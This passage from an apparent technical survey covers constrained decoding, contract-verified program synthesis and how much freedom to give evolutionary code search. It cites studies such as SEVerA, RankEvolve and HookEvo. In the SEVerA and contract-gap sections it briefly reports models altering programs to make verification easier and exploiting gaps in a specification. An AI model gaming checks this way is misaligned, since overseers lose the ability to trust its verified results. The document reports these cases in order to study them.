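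In one example, the variable "num" holds a number and CodeLlama 34B has just written "parseInt(num", but parseInt requires text. With only the grammar enforced, the model continues with a comma and a second argument, which does not compile. The type checker searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds ".toString()", among others. It blocks the comma, and the model then writes ".toString()".

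This search could go on forever because a program can apply one operation after another without limit. Mündler and colleagues stop it when it reaches very complex types, so the checker sometimes blocks a valid program.

The experiments tested models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short programming tasks. Type constraints cut compile errors by more than half when the models wrote new code or translated code between languages. The number of functionally correct programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%. These gains are relative, so a model that solved 60% of the tasks would then solve about 62% or 63%. When the models repaired code that did not compile, the relative gain averaged 37%. The small gain in new code is not surprising, since a program can satisfy every type rule and still return overlapping circles.

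### How blocking tokens distorts the model's choices

Blocking invalid tokens one at a time gives a different mix of programs from writing freely and discarding the invalid ones. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a grammar for five-digit binary strings that permits all 16 strings that start with 1 but only one that starts with 0 (00000).

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that would write all 32 five-digit binary strings equally often. Discarding the invalid strings leaves 17, each with a probability of 1/17. Under constrained decoding, both digits are permitted at the first step, so the model picks 0 half the time. Only zeros are permitted after that, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other 16 valid strings has a probability of 1/32.

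The effect on a real model can be large. When Park and colleagues asked a model for a binary string that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time without constraints but only 30% under this grammar, because it so often got stuck with 00000.

To sample correctly, the software would have to weight each possible token t after the text s by

P(t | s) × c(s, t)

Here P(t | s) is the model's probability for the token, and c(s, t) is the chance that the model would then complete a valid program without constraints. In the example with equally likely strings, c = 1/16 if the string starts with 0 and c = 1 if it starts with 1, which gives the correct odds of 1 to 16. Constrained decoding treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. The exact value of c is usually impractical to compute because it depends on every possible continuation.

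*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the same distortion in terms of the finished text. Let α be the share of the model's probability on permitted tokens at a given step. Constrained decoding divides the original probability of a valid text by the product of its α values. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so its probability rises from 1/32 to 16/32. The programs whose probability rises most are those for which the model repeatedly put much of its probability on forbidden tokens. A search under constrained decoding may therefore spend much of its budget on programs to which the model originally gave low probability.

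Park and colleagues propose a remedy, ASAp, which records the probability it has blocked. In their example, the model initially gives a first digit of 0 a probability of 0.45. After producing 00000, ASAp calculates that the valid strings starting with 0 have a combined probability of less than one in a billion, and lowers the probability of 0 at the first step. With enough samples, the output converges to the correct distribution, but the first sample is no better than it would be without ASAp. *TreeCoder* (2025) compares ASAp with two alternatives that also converge. One keeps many partial programs and periodically resamples them, which suits graphics processors but uses more memory. The other repeatedly revises complete programs, and can converge quickly on structured tasks.

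These corrections are awkward to use in an evolutionary search. ASAp learns them for one prompt, but the search changes the prompt whenever it chooses new parents, so the search would have to draw many candidates from each prompt to benefit. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself with the grammar enforced and rewards it for good complete outputs.

A tight grammar can also harm the model's reasoning. Language models often solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, and a grammar that permits only the final program prevents this. The designer can instead let the model write a free draft first, then apply the grammar when it writes the final program. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* calls this draft-conditioned constrained decoding. It does not weaken the guarantee, because the system never runs the draft.

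### When the checker blocks good programs

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about correctness in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, a more recent test of type constraints. They used the TypeScript checker and all six models from the earlier study, with ten runs for each setting. Models solved more tasks without constraints in all but two settings, where the difference was not significant. On one set of tasks, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without constraints and 72.3% with them.

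There was little to gain in that case, because 98.1% of the model's unconstrained programs already compiled. The losses came largely from valid programs that the checker does not support. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a function defined further down, but the checker does not. In one task, the model began to call a function named isPalindrome that it had not yet defined. The checker allowed only names that already existed, so the model instead called isNaN, a built-in function that tests for something else. The result compiled but was wrong. In other attempts, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

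Blocks of this kind were common. The checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote freely.

Biagiola and colleagues then trained two models to write programs that pass the checker. Qwen's success rate under constraints rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% the retrained model achieved without constraints.

A small DSL avoids part of this problem because a checker can accept exactly the programs in the language. Biagiola and colleagues tested an exact grammar for TOML, a simple configuration file format, and a version of it that forbids the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows the share of files that matched the reference answer.

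| Model | No constraint | Exact grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The exact grammar helped the weakest model a great deal but didn't help the strongest, since that model made almost no syntax errors. A TOML file means the same without the space, but forbidding it made the strongest model run out of time or tokens in nearly all its attempts. Forbidding comments did no harm, even though it removes a whole feature.

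A restriction that goes against a model's strong tendencies can therefore worsen the model's output even if it leaves expressiveness unchanged. The designer of a DSL for a language model would do well to make it resemble ordinary code, down to the spacing, and to test it with the model that will use it.

Researchers are also extending constrained decoding beyond grammar and types. Biagiola and colleagues describe ChopChop, by Nagy and colleagues, as a general framework for making a model's output satisfy semantic properties, which concern what a program means. Checkers for complex properties usually have to reject some valid programs, so semantic constraints could cause the same losses.

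### Translating free code into the grammar

Another option is to let the model write ordinary Python and then translate the result into the restricted language. In *Grammar-obeying program synthesis*, Tao, Ventresque and colleagues (2024) tried this on 28 introductory programming problems, each with a grammar that limits the available functions and data types.

Five language models each wrote one program per problem. Together they solved 27 of the 28 problems, but mostly with code outside the grammar, and no model solved more than five within it. When the prompt included the grammar, the best model solved 11 problems within it, but all five models solved fewer overall. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably follow a grammar more reliably.

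The translation goes through the Python program's structure piece by piece and inserts a dummy expression wherever the grammar has no equivalent. The resulting program always fits the grammar but is often broken. Tao and colleagues put the five translated programs into a starting population of 1,000 and evolved it for up to 300 generations, using only changes that the grammar permits. They scored each candidate on its resemblance to the original Python programs as well as on passing tests, so some of the information lost in translation could still guide the search.

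| Search within the grammar, 30 runs per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| No programs from language models | 8 |
| One translated program, from ChatGPT | 16 |
| Five translated programs, from five models | 21 |

Programs from language models clearly helped the evolutionary search, which solved 21 problems with them but only 12 without them, even given 100 runs per problem. But language models writing unrestricted Python had solved 27 with a single attempt per model, while each evolutionary run could test about 300,000 programs.

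Two of the seven failures had little to do with the grammar. The models calculated the wrong multiple of π in one problem and mishandled negative numbers in the other, and evolution failed to repair these mistakes. The other five failures came from conflicts with the grammar. For example, all five models used Python's built-in "sum" function to average a list, but the grammar lacks that function, so the translation removed the main step. Two text problems needed a list of words, but their grammars had no list variables.

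A designer could easily restore some of these programs. Adding "sum" would not stop any program from halting, since a list has a finite length. Whether an addition is safe in other ways depends on the rules the language must enforce. Tao and colleagues leave that question open, treating their grammars as safe for the experiment and saying that designing and validating safe grammars needs extensive research of its own.

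## The case for free code that must satisfy a contract

A grammar that lacks Python's "sum" function rules out harmless programs along with harmful ones. A contract restricts only the program's result, so the model can write any code. A verifier then accepts the program only if it can prove that the contract holds for every permitted input.

The precondition of a contract states what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition states what it must ensure about its output. For the caching rule discussed earlier, the precondition could be that at least one stored item is not in use. The postcondition would be that the program picks a stored item that is not in use. Without the precondition no program could satisfy the contract, because sometimes there would be nothing it was allowed to discard. Write Φ(x) for the precondition on an input x, and Ψ(x, y) for the postcondition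 on x and an output y. A program f satisfies the contract if

Φ(x) implies Ψ(x, f(x)), for every input x

*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) traces this idea to Cordell Green, who in 1969 treated writing a program as proving a theorem. For complex software, the proofs needed so much human guidance that the method never spread widely. Language models can now write both the code and much of the proof.

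### How SEVerA searches

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, use contracts to build agents, which here means programs that call language models or small neural networks while they run. Such calls make a direct proof hopeless, since nobody can prove what a large neural network will output. The search has to find the program f with the highest average reward on n training examples,

(R(x₁, f(x₁)) + … + R(xₙ, f(xₙ))) / n

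among the programs that satisfy the contract for every input. The reward R is an ordinary score. It covers only the n examples, whereas the contract also covers inputs that nobody has tested, and no reward can make up for breaking it.

The search has four stages:

1. **Ideation.** A language model called the planner proposes components for the task. Each component wraps a model call in a small contract of its own.
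2. **Search.** The planner writes a candidate program that uses these components. It writes in a subset of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The subset has loops, conditions and function calls, so it allows far more than VERA-TN's scoring language.
3. **Verification.** Dafny tries to prove that the candidate always ends and satisfies the overall contract. If it fails, the planner receives the parts that Dafny could not verify and tries again.
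4. **Learning.** If the called models have open weights, the software can train them to earn more reward and to satisfy their own contracts more often.

The software keeps the verified programs, runs the best one on the training examples, and shows the planner where that program did badly. This cycle ran for up to ten rounds in the experiments.

One task is to recover the formula y = √(1.23x) from noisy data. The contract requires an output of at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is larger. One candidate returned ax + b, where two small networks supply a and b, each between 0 and 1. Dafny could not verify it because it violates the contract when a and b are both 0. Another candidate returned a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. When x is between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so x^d is at least x^0.8. When x is larger, x^d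 is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Since a is at least 1, multiplying by it cannot lower the result, so the contract holds for every permitted a and d. Training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula.

### A guarded model call, step by step

The proof above relies on a and d staying within their limits, whatever the networks output. A guarded call ensures this as follows:

1. Ordinary code builds the model's prompt from the input.
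2. The model answers, and ordinary code extracts the part that matters.
3. A checker tests the postcondition on this particular input and answer. If the answer passes, the call returns it.
4. If the answer fails, the next prompt includes the conditions it broke. The model had five attempts in the experiments.
5. If every attempt fails, the call runs a fallback, a simple program that Dafny has already proved to satisfy the contract.

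For the numbers a and d, the fallback moves an out-of-range value to the nearest limit. For an airline's customer service agent, the answer is a list of actions, such as cancelling a booking, which the checker compares with the airline's rules. The fallback transfers the customer to a human, which the rules always permit.

A guarded call returns either a result that passed the check or the fallback's result, so it meets its contract regardless of the model's weights. The proof about the rest of the program relies only on that contract. Retraining the model, or replacing it with one that writes gibberish, can therefore change how often the fallback runs but cannot break the guarantee. Unlike constrained decoding, the method also works with closed models, because it needs only their finished answers.

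The guarantee assumes that the checkers are correct and that Dafny preserves the programs' meaning when it translates them into Python, the language the finished agents run in. People also give the verifier facts about library functions, such as how powers behave, which Banerjee and colleagues take as true. If two of these facts contradicted each other, the verifier could prove anything.

### Results with and without contracts

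HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench are collections of Dafny programs without the annotations a verifier needs, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. The agent, which calls Claude Sonnet 4.5, must add these annotations. Models sometimes alter the program to make it easier to verify, so the contract forbids any other change. The other two tasks come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and use the small open model Qwen3-8B. For these tasks, the contract requires every action to follow the company's rules.

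The table shows success rates, with contract violation rates in parentheses. The unconstrained version runs the same search but accepts any program with valid syntax and types. The competing systems are hand-built agents.

| Task | Best rival | Search without constraints | Search with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
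| Customer service, retail | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
| Customer service, airline | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |

The zeros in the last column are expected, given the proof. The rival method in the customer-service task also has no violations, because it checks every action against the same rules at run time. A run-time monitor is enough for rules that can be checked one action at a time. The proof matters more in the formula task, where the contract covers every possible x. Banerjee and colleagues tried 35 formulas and obtained a proved program for 33. PySR, a standard tool for this task, broke the contract on 22 of the 35, and a method based on language models broke it on 11 or 12, depending on the noise.

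On school maths problems, in which the agent must produce a valid formula, retraining the model raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%. The agent produced no invalid formulas before or after retraining. The test set had only about 50 questions, so the gain is about six more correct answers.

### Do the constraints improve performance?

Banerjee and colleagues argue that constraints also produce better agents, because ruling out shortcuts removes bad candidates and pushes the search towards good ones. This is plausible, since a planner that often proposes shortcuts meets the condition given earlier for when a constraint helps.

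The evidence for it is weak in customer service. Excluding the training examples and those in the planner's prompt leaves 97 retail and 38 airline conversations, so the constrained search passed only about four more retail conversations and three more airline ones than the unconstrained search. That difference could easily be luck. On HumanEvalDafny the gap is about 12 programs out of roughly 100, which is too large to dismiss as luck.

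But the two versions differed in more than which candidates they excluded. In customer service, the unconstrained version's planner never received the formal policy rules. The unconstrained version also didn't require its programs to check each answer, retry after a failure or have a fallback.

Another experiment in the paper helps to separate these effects. Banerjee and colleagues kept the guarded calls on HumanEvalDafny but stopped telling the model which conditions its rejected answer had broken. The success rate fell from 97.0% to 88.8%. The search without constraints reached 84.8%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depends on error messages, which a search could use without proving anything or excluding any candidate. A fair test of the claim would give both versions the same rules, retries and messages, and let only one accept unproved programs.

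The fallback explains little of the gain. It supplied the final answer in 5.1% of cases on HumanEvalDafny, 7.9% on DafnyBench, 15.6% in the retail domain and 21.6% in the airline domain. Used alone, it succeeds about 5% of the time on HumanEvalDafny and in customer service. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the improvement must come from removing bad candidates, but their figures rule out only the fallback as an explanation. The fallback also has a practical drawback in the airline domain, where it sent more than one conversation in five to a human.

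They do prove that constraints need not reduce performance. The proof wraps any model in a guard whose postcondition is the full contract. The guarded version returns the model's answer when the contract permits it and the fallback's answer otherwise. If the reward ranks every permitted answer above every forbidden one, this substitution never lowers the reward. The theorem shows that a good program exists within the constraints, but not that the constraints help a search find it.

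Checking took little time in these tasks. On HumanEvalDafny, the constrained agent took 18.2 seconds per program, the unconstrained one 15.7 seconds, and a plain model call 9.8 seconds. In customer service, the constrained agents were about 10% faster than the unconstrained ones. Proving the agent itself takes additional time, but this is needed only once.

### Counterexamples in place of scores

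A failed check can give the model much more information than a low score can. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) bases its search on this. The programs solve planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, which require a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

The model writes a heuristic function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Hill climbing then moves to any next state with a lower estimate, and gets stuck if there is none. Pereira and colleagues want functions that are "direct", meaning that hill climbing from the start never gets stuck before the goal, whichever lower-estimate states it chooses. Because the estimate falls at every step, the solver never revisits a state, and with finitely many states it must reach the goal.

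The checker follows these downward paths through a training task. It stops at the first state where no next state has a lower estimate, and gives the model that state, its estimate and the estimates of all the next states. In one task, two blocks had to swap places, so each blocked the other's destination. The first heuristic function gave the starting state an estimate of 4. Lifting either block raised the estimate to 5, because the function detected the blockage only once the arm was holding a block. The final function detects the blockage from the start and gives an estimate of 6, so lifting a block now lowers it to 5.

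Pereira and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one that generates 25 functions for each type of problem and keeps the function that solves the most training tasks. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new method needed an average of 3.4 candidates per run. Its functions solved an average of 623.3 of 900 larger test tasks over three runs, using only hill climbing. The earlier method solved 573 using a more thorough search that can backtrack. The new method did better on six of the ten types of problem and worse on three. Checking took about 11 minutes per type, compared with the 206 processor-hours reported for the earlier method.

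They also ran the same repair loop without the property. The feedback included only which training task the function had failed to solve and how many states the solver had explored. The resulting functions solved 572.7 tasks with backtracking and 412.3 by hill climbing. This comparison is better controlled than SEVerA's because the model and the loop stayed the same. But the goal set for the model and the detail of the feedback both changed, so the benefit of the counterexamples alone remains unknown.

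The checker examines only the training tasks and treats a task as passed if it finds no counterexample within 30 seconds, so it does not prove that a function is direct. Only one of 2,700 test runs got stuck, which suggests that directness usually carries over to larger tasks. But nearly a third of the runs ended without a solution, almost all because they ran out of time, and some of those might have got stuck if they had run longer.

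### Searching for algorithms that come with proofs

Some researchers have combined language models with full verification of algorithms. *AutoICE* (2025) uses evolutionary search to produce C code that a verifier can check. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and verified more than thirty algorithms from the research literature, including the Hopcroft–Tarjan test of whether a network stays connected after losing any two of its points. This work produced new proofs for algorithms that were already known.

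*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) goes further and has the model design the algorithm as well. The task is to find the best string of n zeros and ones by querying the scores of as few strings as possible. The model proposes an algorithm and writes it in the proof language Lean. Lean then checks that the algorithm meets a series of requirements, such as responding to the scores it receives. Finally, the model has to prove an upper limit on the average number of queries.

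For this it invents a "potential", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the algorithm is from the best string. Suppose that at every step the potential falls by at least ε with a probability of at least p. Suppose also that it rises with a probability of at most p/2, and rises by more than ε with a probability of at most εp/4. A large rise can cost at most 1, so the average fall per step is at least

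εp − εp/2 − εp/4 = εp/4

The potential starts at 1 or less, so the algorithm needs at most 4/(εp) queries on average. For example, if it has about a 1/n chance of making progress of about 1/n, this bound is proportional to n².

This process never runs the algorithm on test problems. Two runs repeated the process, one for three generations and the other for five, and each generation started from the previous algorithm to find one with a better proved limit. These two runs resemble an evolutionary search that uses proofs instead of scores, but most runs made only one pass.

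The most interesting result concerns CycleUncover, a problem that Lehre invented so that the model could not have seen its solution. The positions in the string correspond to points on a hidden ring, and the task is to select as many points as possible without selecting two neighbours. A standard evolutionary algorithm, which flips random digits and keeps changes that do not lower the score, needs exponentially many queries. The model's algorithm tests pairs of points and uses the score to tell whether they are neighbours. It follows the neighbours round the ring, giving the points alternating colours, and then selects all the points of one colour. Finding each neighbour takes about n queries and there are about n points, so the total is proportional to n². The proof took 2,373 lines of Lean.

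Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 produced a complete proof. When Lehre asked for the algorithm and proof together rather than in separate stages, the model returned random search for CycleUncover, with a proof that it works in exponential time.

### What a proof leaves open

Arnania and colleagues note that a full specification is often as hard to write as the program. Defenders of contracts can reply that a contract need only cover the hard rules, which an airline has already written down, and that one contract serves every candidate in a search. A contract may still contain gaps. An early version of Lehre's requirements included proof that the algorithm differs from random search in at least one state. A model could pass by adding a state that the algorithm never enters. Lehre closed this gap by requiring that the state be reachable, but only after a human noticed it. A search can exploit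 such a gap as easily as a faulty evaluator, and the verifier will certify the result.

A useless program can also satisfy a correct contract. Returning a Dafny program unchanged makes no forbidden edits, the formula "0" is always valid, and an agent that transfers every customer to a human breaks no rules. SEVerA ranks verified programs by reward, so the contract only has to state what must never happen. Lehre's method has no score to catch useless programs. One of its 12 complete proofs is for an algorithm whose proved bound is exponential, like that of random search. Another algorithm uses few queries to discover a network's links, then solves the remaining vertex cover problem without further queries. The proof counts only queries and not this computation, which may take exponential time.

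Finally, a program may satisfy its contract without anyone being able to prove it. On one standard problem, Lehre's model proved an upper bound proportional to n³ on the queries made by an algorithm that needs only about n². Once Lehre supplied a single inequality, the model proved an n² bound for an algorithm of the same kind. A search that ranks algorithms by their proved bounds can therefore discard a better algorithm because its proof is harder. Better provers will reduce this problem, and the verified Hopcroft–Tarjan test suggests that models can already handle difficult proofs with human review. SEVerA's guarded calls also help, because the verifier has to check only the simple code around each model call.

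Most of these tasks are still some way from discovering new algorithms. SEVerA's agents annotate existing programs, recover known formulas and serve customers. Pereira and colleagues obtained new heuristic functions, but for standard puzzles. CycleUncover yielded a new algorithm with a proof, but Lehre designed the problem to have an efficient solution. The method is also elementary once the neighbours are known. None of this work has set a record on an open problem, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have.

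A more informative test would let a model write Borg's whole scheduler, including the filter, under a contract that it never assigns a job to a machine too small for it. Any gain in efficiency would still have to come from the score, because efficiency depends on which jobs arrive.

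## Does more freedom bring better discoveries?

AlphaEvolve's successes do not show what its larger editable region contributed, and its ablation covered only one narrower region on one problem. Researchers have since varied the freedom of a search more deliberately in experiments, and have examined old runs to find which changes raised the score.

### Three starting points for one search engine

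The most direct test comes from text search. Nian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RankEvolve*, used OpenEvolve and the model GPT-5.2 to evolve the rule by which a search engine ranks documents. Their main starting point was BM25, a long-established formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Each shared word contributes

rarity × 1.9f / (f + 0.9(0.6 + 0.4L))

where f is how often the word occurs in the document and L is the document's length divided by the average length. In a document of average length, a word's rarity counts once if the word occurs once, 1.46 times if it occurs three times, and 1.74 times if it occurs ten times. Repeating a word therefore helps a document less and less.

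Nian and colleagues wrote three seed programs that all compute this formula and so behave identically at the start. They differ in what the model may change:

- The "constrained" seed keeps the formula. The model can change its numbers and choose between ready-made variants of its parts, such as two ways of measuring rarity.
- The "composable" seed lets the model rewrite the parts or add new ones, but fixes the order in which the program uses them.
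- The "freeform" seed fixes only how the program communicates with the evaluator. The model can change how the program represents queries and documents and how it scores them.

The evaluator ran each candidate on 12 collections of documents and queries. Four-fifths of the score was the share of relevant documents that appeared in the first 100 results, and one-fifth measured how well the program ordered the first ten. Nian and colleagues then tested the best programs on 16 collections that the search had not used.

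| Version | Best program found at | 12 search datasets | 16 held-out datasets | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BM25 | Start | 40.30 | 49.77 | 57 ms |
| Constrained | Step 115 of 200 | 42.87 | 50.47 | 59 ms |
| Composable | Step 185 of 200 | 43.31 | 51.33 | 111 ms |
| Freeform | Step 177 of 200 | 44.35 | 51.20 | 172 ms |
| Freeform, longer search | Step 293 of 300 | 44.58 | 52.22 | 649 ms |

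On the datasets used in the search, the score rises with each increase in freedom. Nian and colleagues say that it also rises steadily on the held-out datasets, but after 200 steps the composable version scores slightly higher on them than the freeform one. The freeform version takes the lead only after 300 steps, and the other two versions were not run for that long. The composable version found its best program 15 steps before its search ended, so it might have improved further with more steps.

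The differences are also small for an experiment that seems to have run each version once. Nian and colleagues report no repeat runs, and the two freeform rows are two stages of the same run. Between those stages, the score rose by only 0.23 on the search datasets but by 1.02 on the held-out ones, so the composable version's held-out lead of 0.13 is very weak evidence of an advantage. The freeform version's lead of 1.04 on the search datasets is more convincing, but another run might shrink it.

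There is no sign here that a narrower search carries over better to new data, although theory suggests it should. The constrained version kept 27% of its improvement on the search datasets when tested on the held-out ones. The composable version kept 52%, and the freeform version kept 35% after 200 steps and 57% after 300. The search and held-out datasets differ in difficulty, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

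The freeform version's gain was also uneven. After 200 steps, it found more of the relevant documents than the original BM25 but put the top ten results in a slightly worse order. Across the 16 held-out datasets, the published scores for this order average 35.4 for the freeform version and 35.8 for BM25. The evaluator gave four times as much weight to finding documents as to ordering the top ten, so the trade was good by that measure, though perhaps not for a user.

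Freedom did produce a very different program. The final freeform version compares the query with each document in four ways: by whole words, the first five letters of each word, pairs of neighbouring words, and three-character fragments. It also gives extra credit to documents that match many of the query's words, and almost ignores very common words. The constrained version could not have added any of these comparisons. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that most of these ideas are familiar to specialists in text search, but they know of no published formula that combines them this way.

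### The price of the better score

These extra comparisons take time. The longer freeform search produced a program that takes more than 11 times as long per query as BM25. Search engines often use BM25 for a quick first selection that a slower method then re-ranks, so an eleven-fold delay could easily rule out the new program. Most of the delay came late in the run, when the time per query rose from 172 milliseconds at step 177 to 649 at step 293.

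Nian and colleagues showed the model how long each program took to run, but speed did not count towards the score and the instructions did not mention it. They suggest adding speed to the score in future work. An evaluator could also enforce a time limit by rejecting any program that exceeds it.

The constrained version stayed fast without any such rule because it could do little except run the same formula with different numbers. A narrow program space can therefore enforce requirements that the designer forgot to state. In a free search, the designer has to anticipate every requirement that matters and make sure the evaluator measures it.

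Some of the freeform version's advantage in score may come from spending more time on each query, which the designer could also have allowed in a narrower search. On the held-out datasets after 200 steps, the composable program was as good as the freeform one and took about two-thirds as long.

### Strong models gain more from freedom than weak ones

GPT-5.2 wrote every program in that experiment, so it cannot show whether the value of freedom depends on the model. Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HookEvo*, tested this with three models. Their search evolved a harness, the software around an AI agent that decides what the agent sees and which of its actions go ahead. The agent itself was always the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Three larger models took turns at improving its harness, each with three levels of freedom:

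- **Text only:** the model could rewrite the agent's written instructions.
- **One component:** it could replace the instructions or one of three pieces of code, such as the check on the agent's next action.
- **Several components:** it could rewrite the instructions and code together, including information that different pieces of code share.

The agent then attempted tasks from four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household chores, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The other three involve databases, online shopping and computer commands. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agent completed, with the results for those three averaged.

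| Model improving the harness | ALFWorld: text / one / several | Other three: text / one / several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.9 / 14.1 / 48.6 | 39.9 / 41.1 / 41.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26.9 / 30.0 / 52.9 | 41.3 / 38.9 / 40.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.2 / 33.3 / 95.4 | 41.7 / 43.6 / 53.5 |

The three models did about equally well with text alone, but Sol was far ahead when given the most freedom. Huang and colleagues report that moving from text alone to several components raised the average over all four benchmarks by 25.9 points for Sol, 7.2 for Luna and 5.8 for Terra. But ALFWorld accounts for about two-thirds of Sol's gain and nearly all of Luna's. On the other three benchmarks together, Terra did slightly worse with the most freedom than with text alone.

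The ALFWorld result shows why a small increase in freedom may achieve little. Sol's harness records what the agent is carrying and where it has looked, and a separate check uses that record to stop the agent from leaving before it has picked up the object. Neither the record nor the check helps on its own, so a search that can change only one component at a time would test each alone, find no improvement and discard it. AlphaEvolve's matrix optimiser likewise combined changes to several parts of one program.

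Huang and colleagues ran the finished harnesses three times, which measures variation in the agent's performance but not in the search. They report the highest test average measured during Sol's search, so Sol's figures are probably somewhat too high. These flaws are unlikely to explain a rise from 33% to 95% on ALFWorld, but they could easily explain differences of a few points. The experiment also concerns the software around an agent, and the effect may be smaller for mathematical constructions or scheduling rules.

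### A restricted language against ordinary Python

The choice of programming language also affects how much freedom the model has. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) compared a domain-specific language (DSL) of 91 functions with ordinary Python on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs to carry out the rule.

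When the model simply wrote several programs and the software submitted the two most promising, the model solved more puzzles in Python than in the DSL. This held at all five budgets, from one to 16 programs per puzzle, in all three repetitions. Because the larger budgets included the programs from the smaller ones, these results amount to three independent comparisons rather than fifteen.

The gap nearly closed when a short evolutionary search recombined the programs without calling the model again. Starting from two programs per puzzle, it solved an average of 9.2 more puzzles with the DSL and 6.1 more with Python. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that the model is more fluent in Python, while a small vocabulary suits the mechanical changes that evolution makes. The Python programs also crashed in numerical libraries 4.4 times as often. A designer who relies on the model for every change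 may therefore do better with Python, while one who also uses random edits that take little compute may lose little by using a DSL.

The DSL methods together solved 72 of the 120 puzzles, and adding the Python experiments raised the total to 81, counting a puzzle as solved only if a method solved it in at least two of three runs. Some of the nine extra puzzles may be due more to the additional attempts than to Python. The DSL's expressiveness was not the main obstacle, since for 106 of the puzzles at least one DSL program reproduced every example. But no DSL method solved more than 68, because many of the programs fitted the examples and then failed on the new grid.

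### Changing the accepted answers instead of the programs

A designer can also leave the programs unrestricted and change which answers the evaluator accepts. The strongest evidence on this approach comes from Gideoni and colleagues, who compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods to find out whether elaborate search systems are worth their complexity.

Random sampling sends the same prompt to the model about 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then adds three of them to the prompt for the next 20, and so on for ten rounds before starting over. It picks those three at random from the programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

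Each method had a $20 budget for model calls on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and random sampling did so on four. These results suggest that ShinkaEvolve's complex rules for choosing parents contribute little at this budget. They do not show that sequential sampling is better, since ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the expense.

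Gideoni and colleagues then changed the accepted answers for four of the problems. The uncertainty inequality problem involves a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The task is to find an f that makes A(f) × A(f̂) as small as possible.

The original evaluator accepted functions of the form

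f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) e^(−πx²)

with f(0) = 0. Each H is a standard polynomial in √(2π)x, called a Hermite polynomial, whose degree is the number written after it. A function of this form equals its own Fourier transform, so the program only has to supply the α values. The new evaluator accepted eight terms instead of four. Every function allowed before is still allowed, since the extra α values can be zero, so the best possible result cannot be worse.

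The other three changes made the solution space smaller. One capped the radius of each circle in the packing problem. The other two limited step functions to ten steps, in the second autocorrelation inequality (related to the third, described earlier) and in Erdős's minimum overlap problem. In the overlap problem, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. The ranges in the table cover ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods.

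| Problem | Better result | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | Eight terms instead of four | 0.3521 | 0.3482 |
| Circle packing | Higher | No radius above 0.1 | 2.632 to 2.636 | 2.514 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | Ten steps only | 0.874 to 0.896 | 0.867 to 0.868 |
| Minimum overlap | Lower | Ten steps only | 0.3810 to 0.3812 | 0.3824 |

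All three methods reached 0.3482 on the uncertainty inequality with the same $20 budget. Earlier searches, including AlphaEvolve's, had improved the published bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Changing which functions were accepted therefore improved the bound more than ten times as much as searching harder among the old ones.

But this change gave the language model no more freedom. It could write any Python program before and after, and the only difference was that the evaluator accepted a longer list of numbers. The result supports the conclusion that the people who formulate a problem can limit its results more than the search method does. It can be mistaken for evidence for free programs because Gideoni and colleagues call the change a larger "search space".

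The new formulation also made the calculation easier. In their original form, these polynomials have a leading coefficient of 2 to the power of the degree, which is 4,096 for degree 12 but about 268 million for degree 28, the highest in the new version. Such large numbers cause rounding errors, so Gideoni and colleagues rescaled every polynomial to have a leading coefficient of 1. Rescaling does not add any functions, and all the methods had already reached the same value with only four terms, so the gain probably came from the extra terms. But the searches might not have found it without rescaling.

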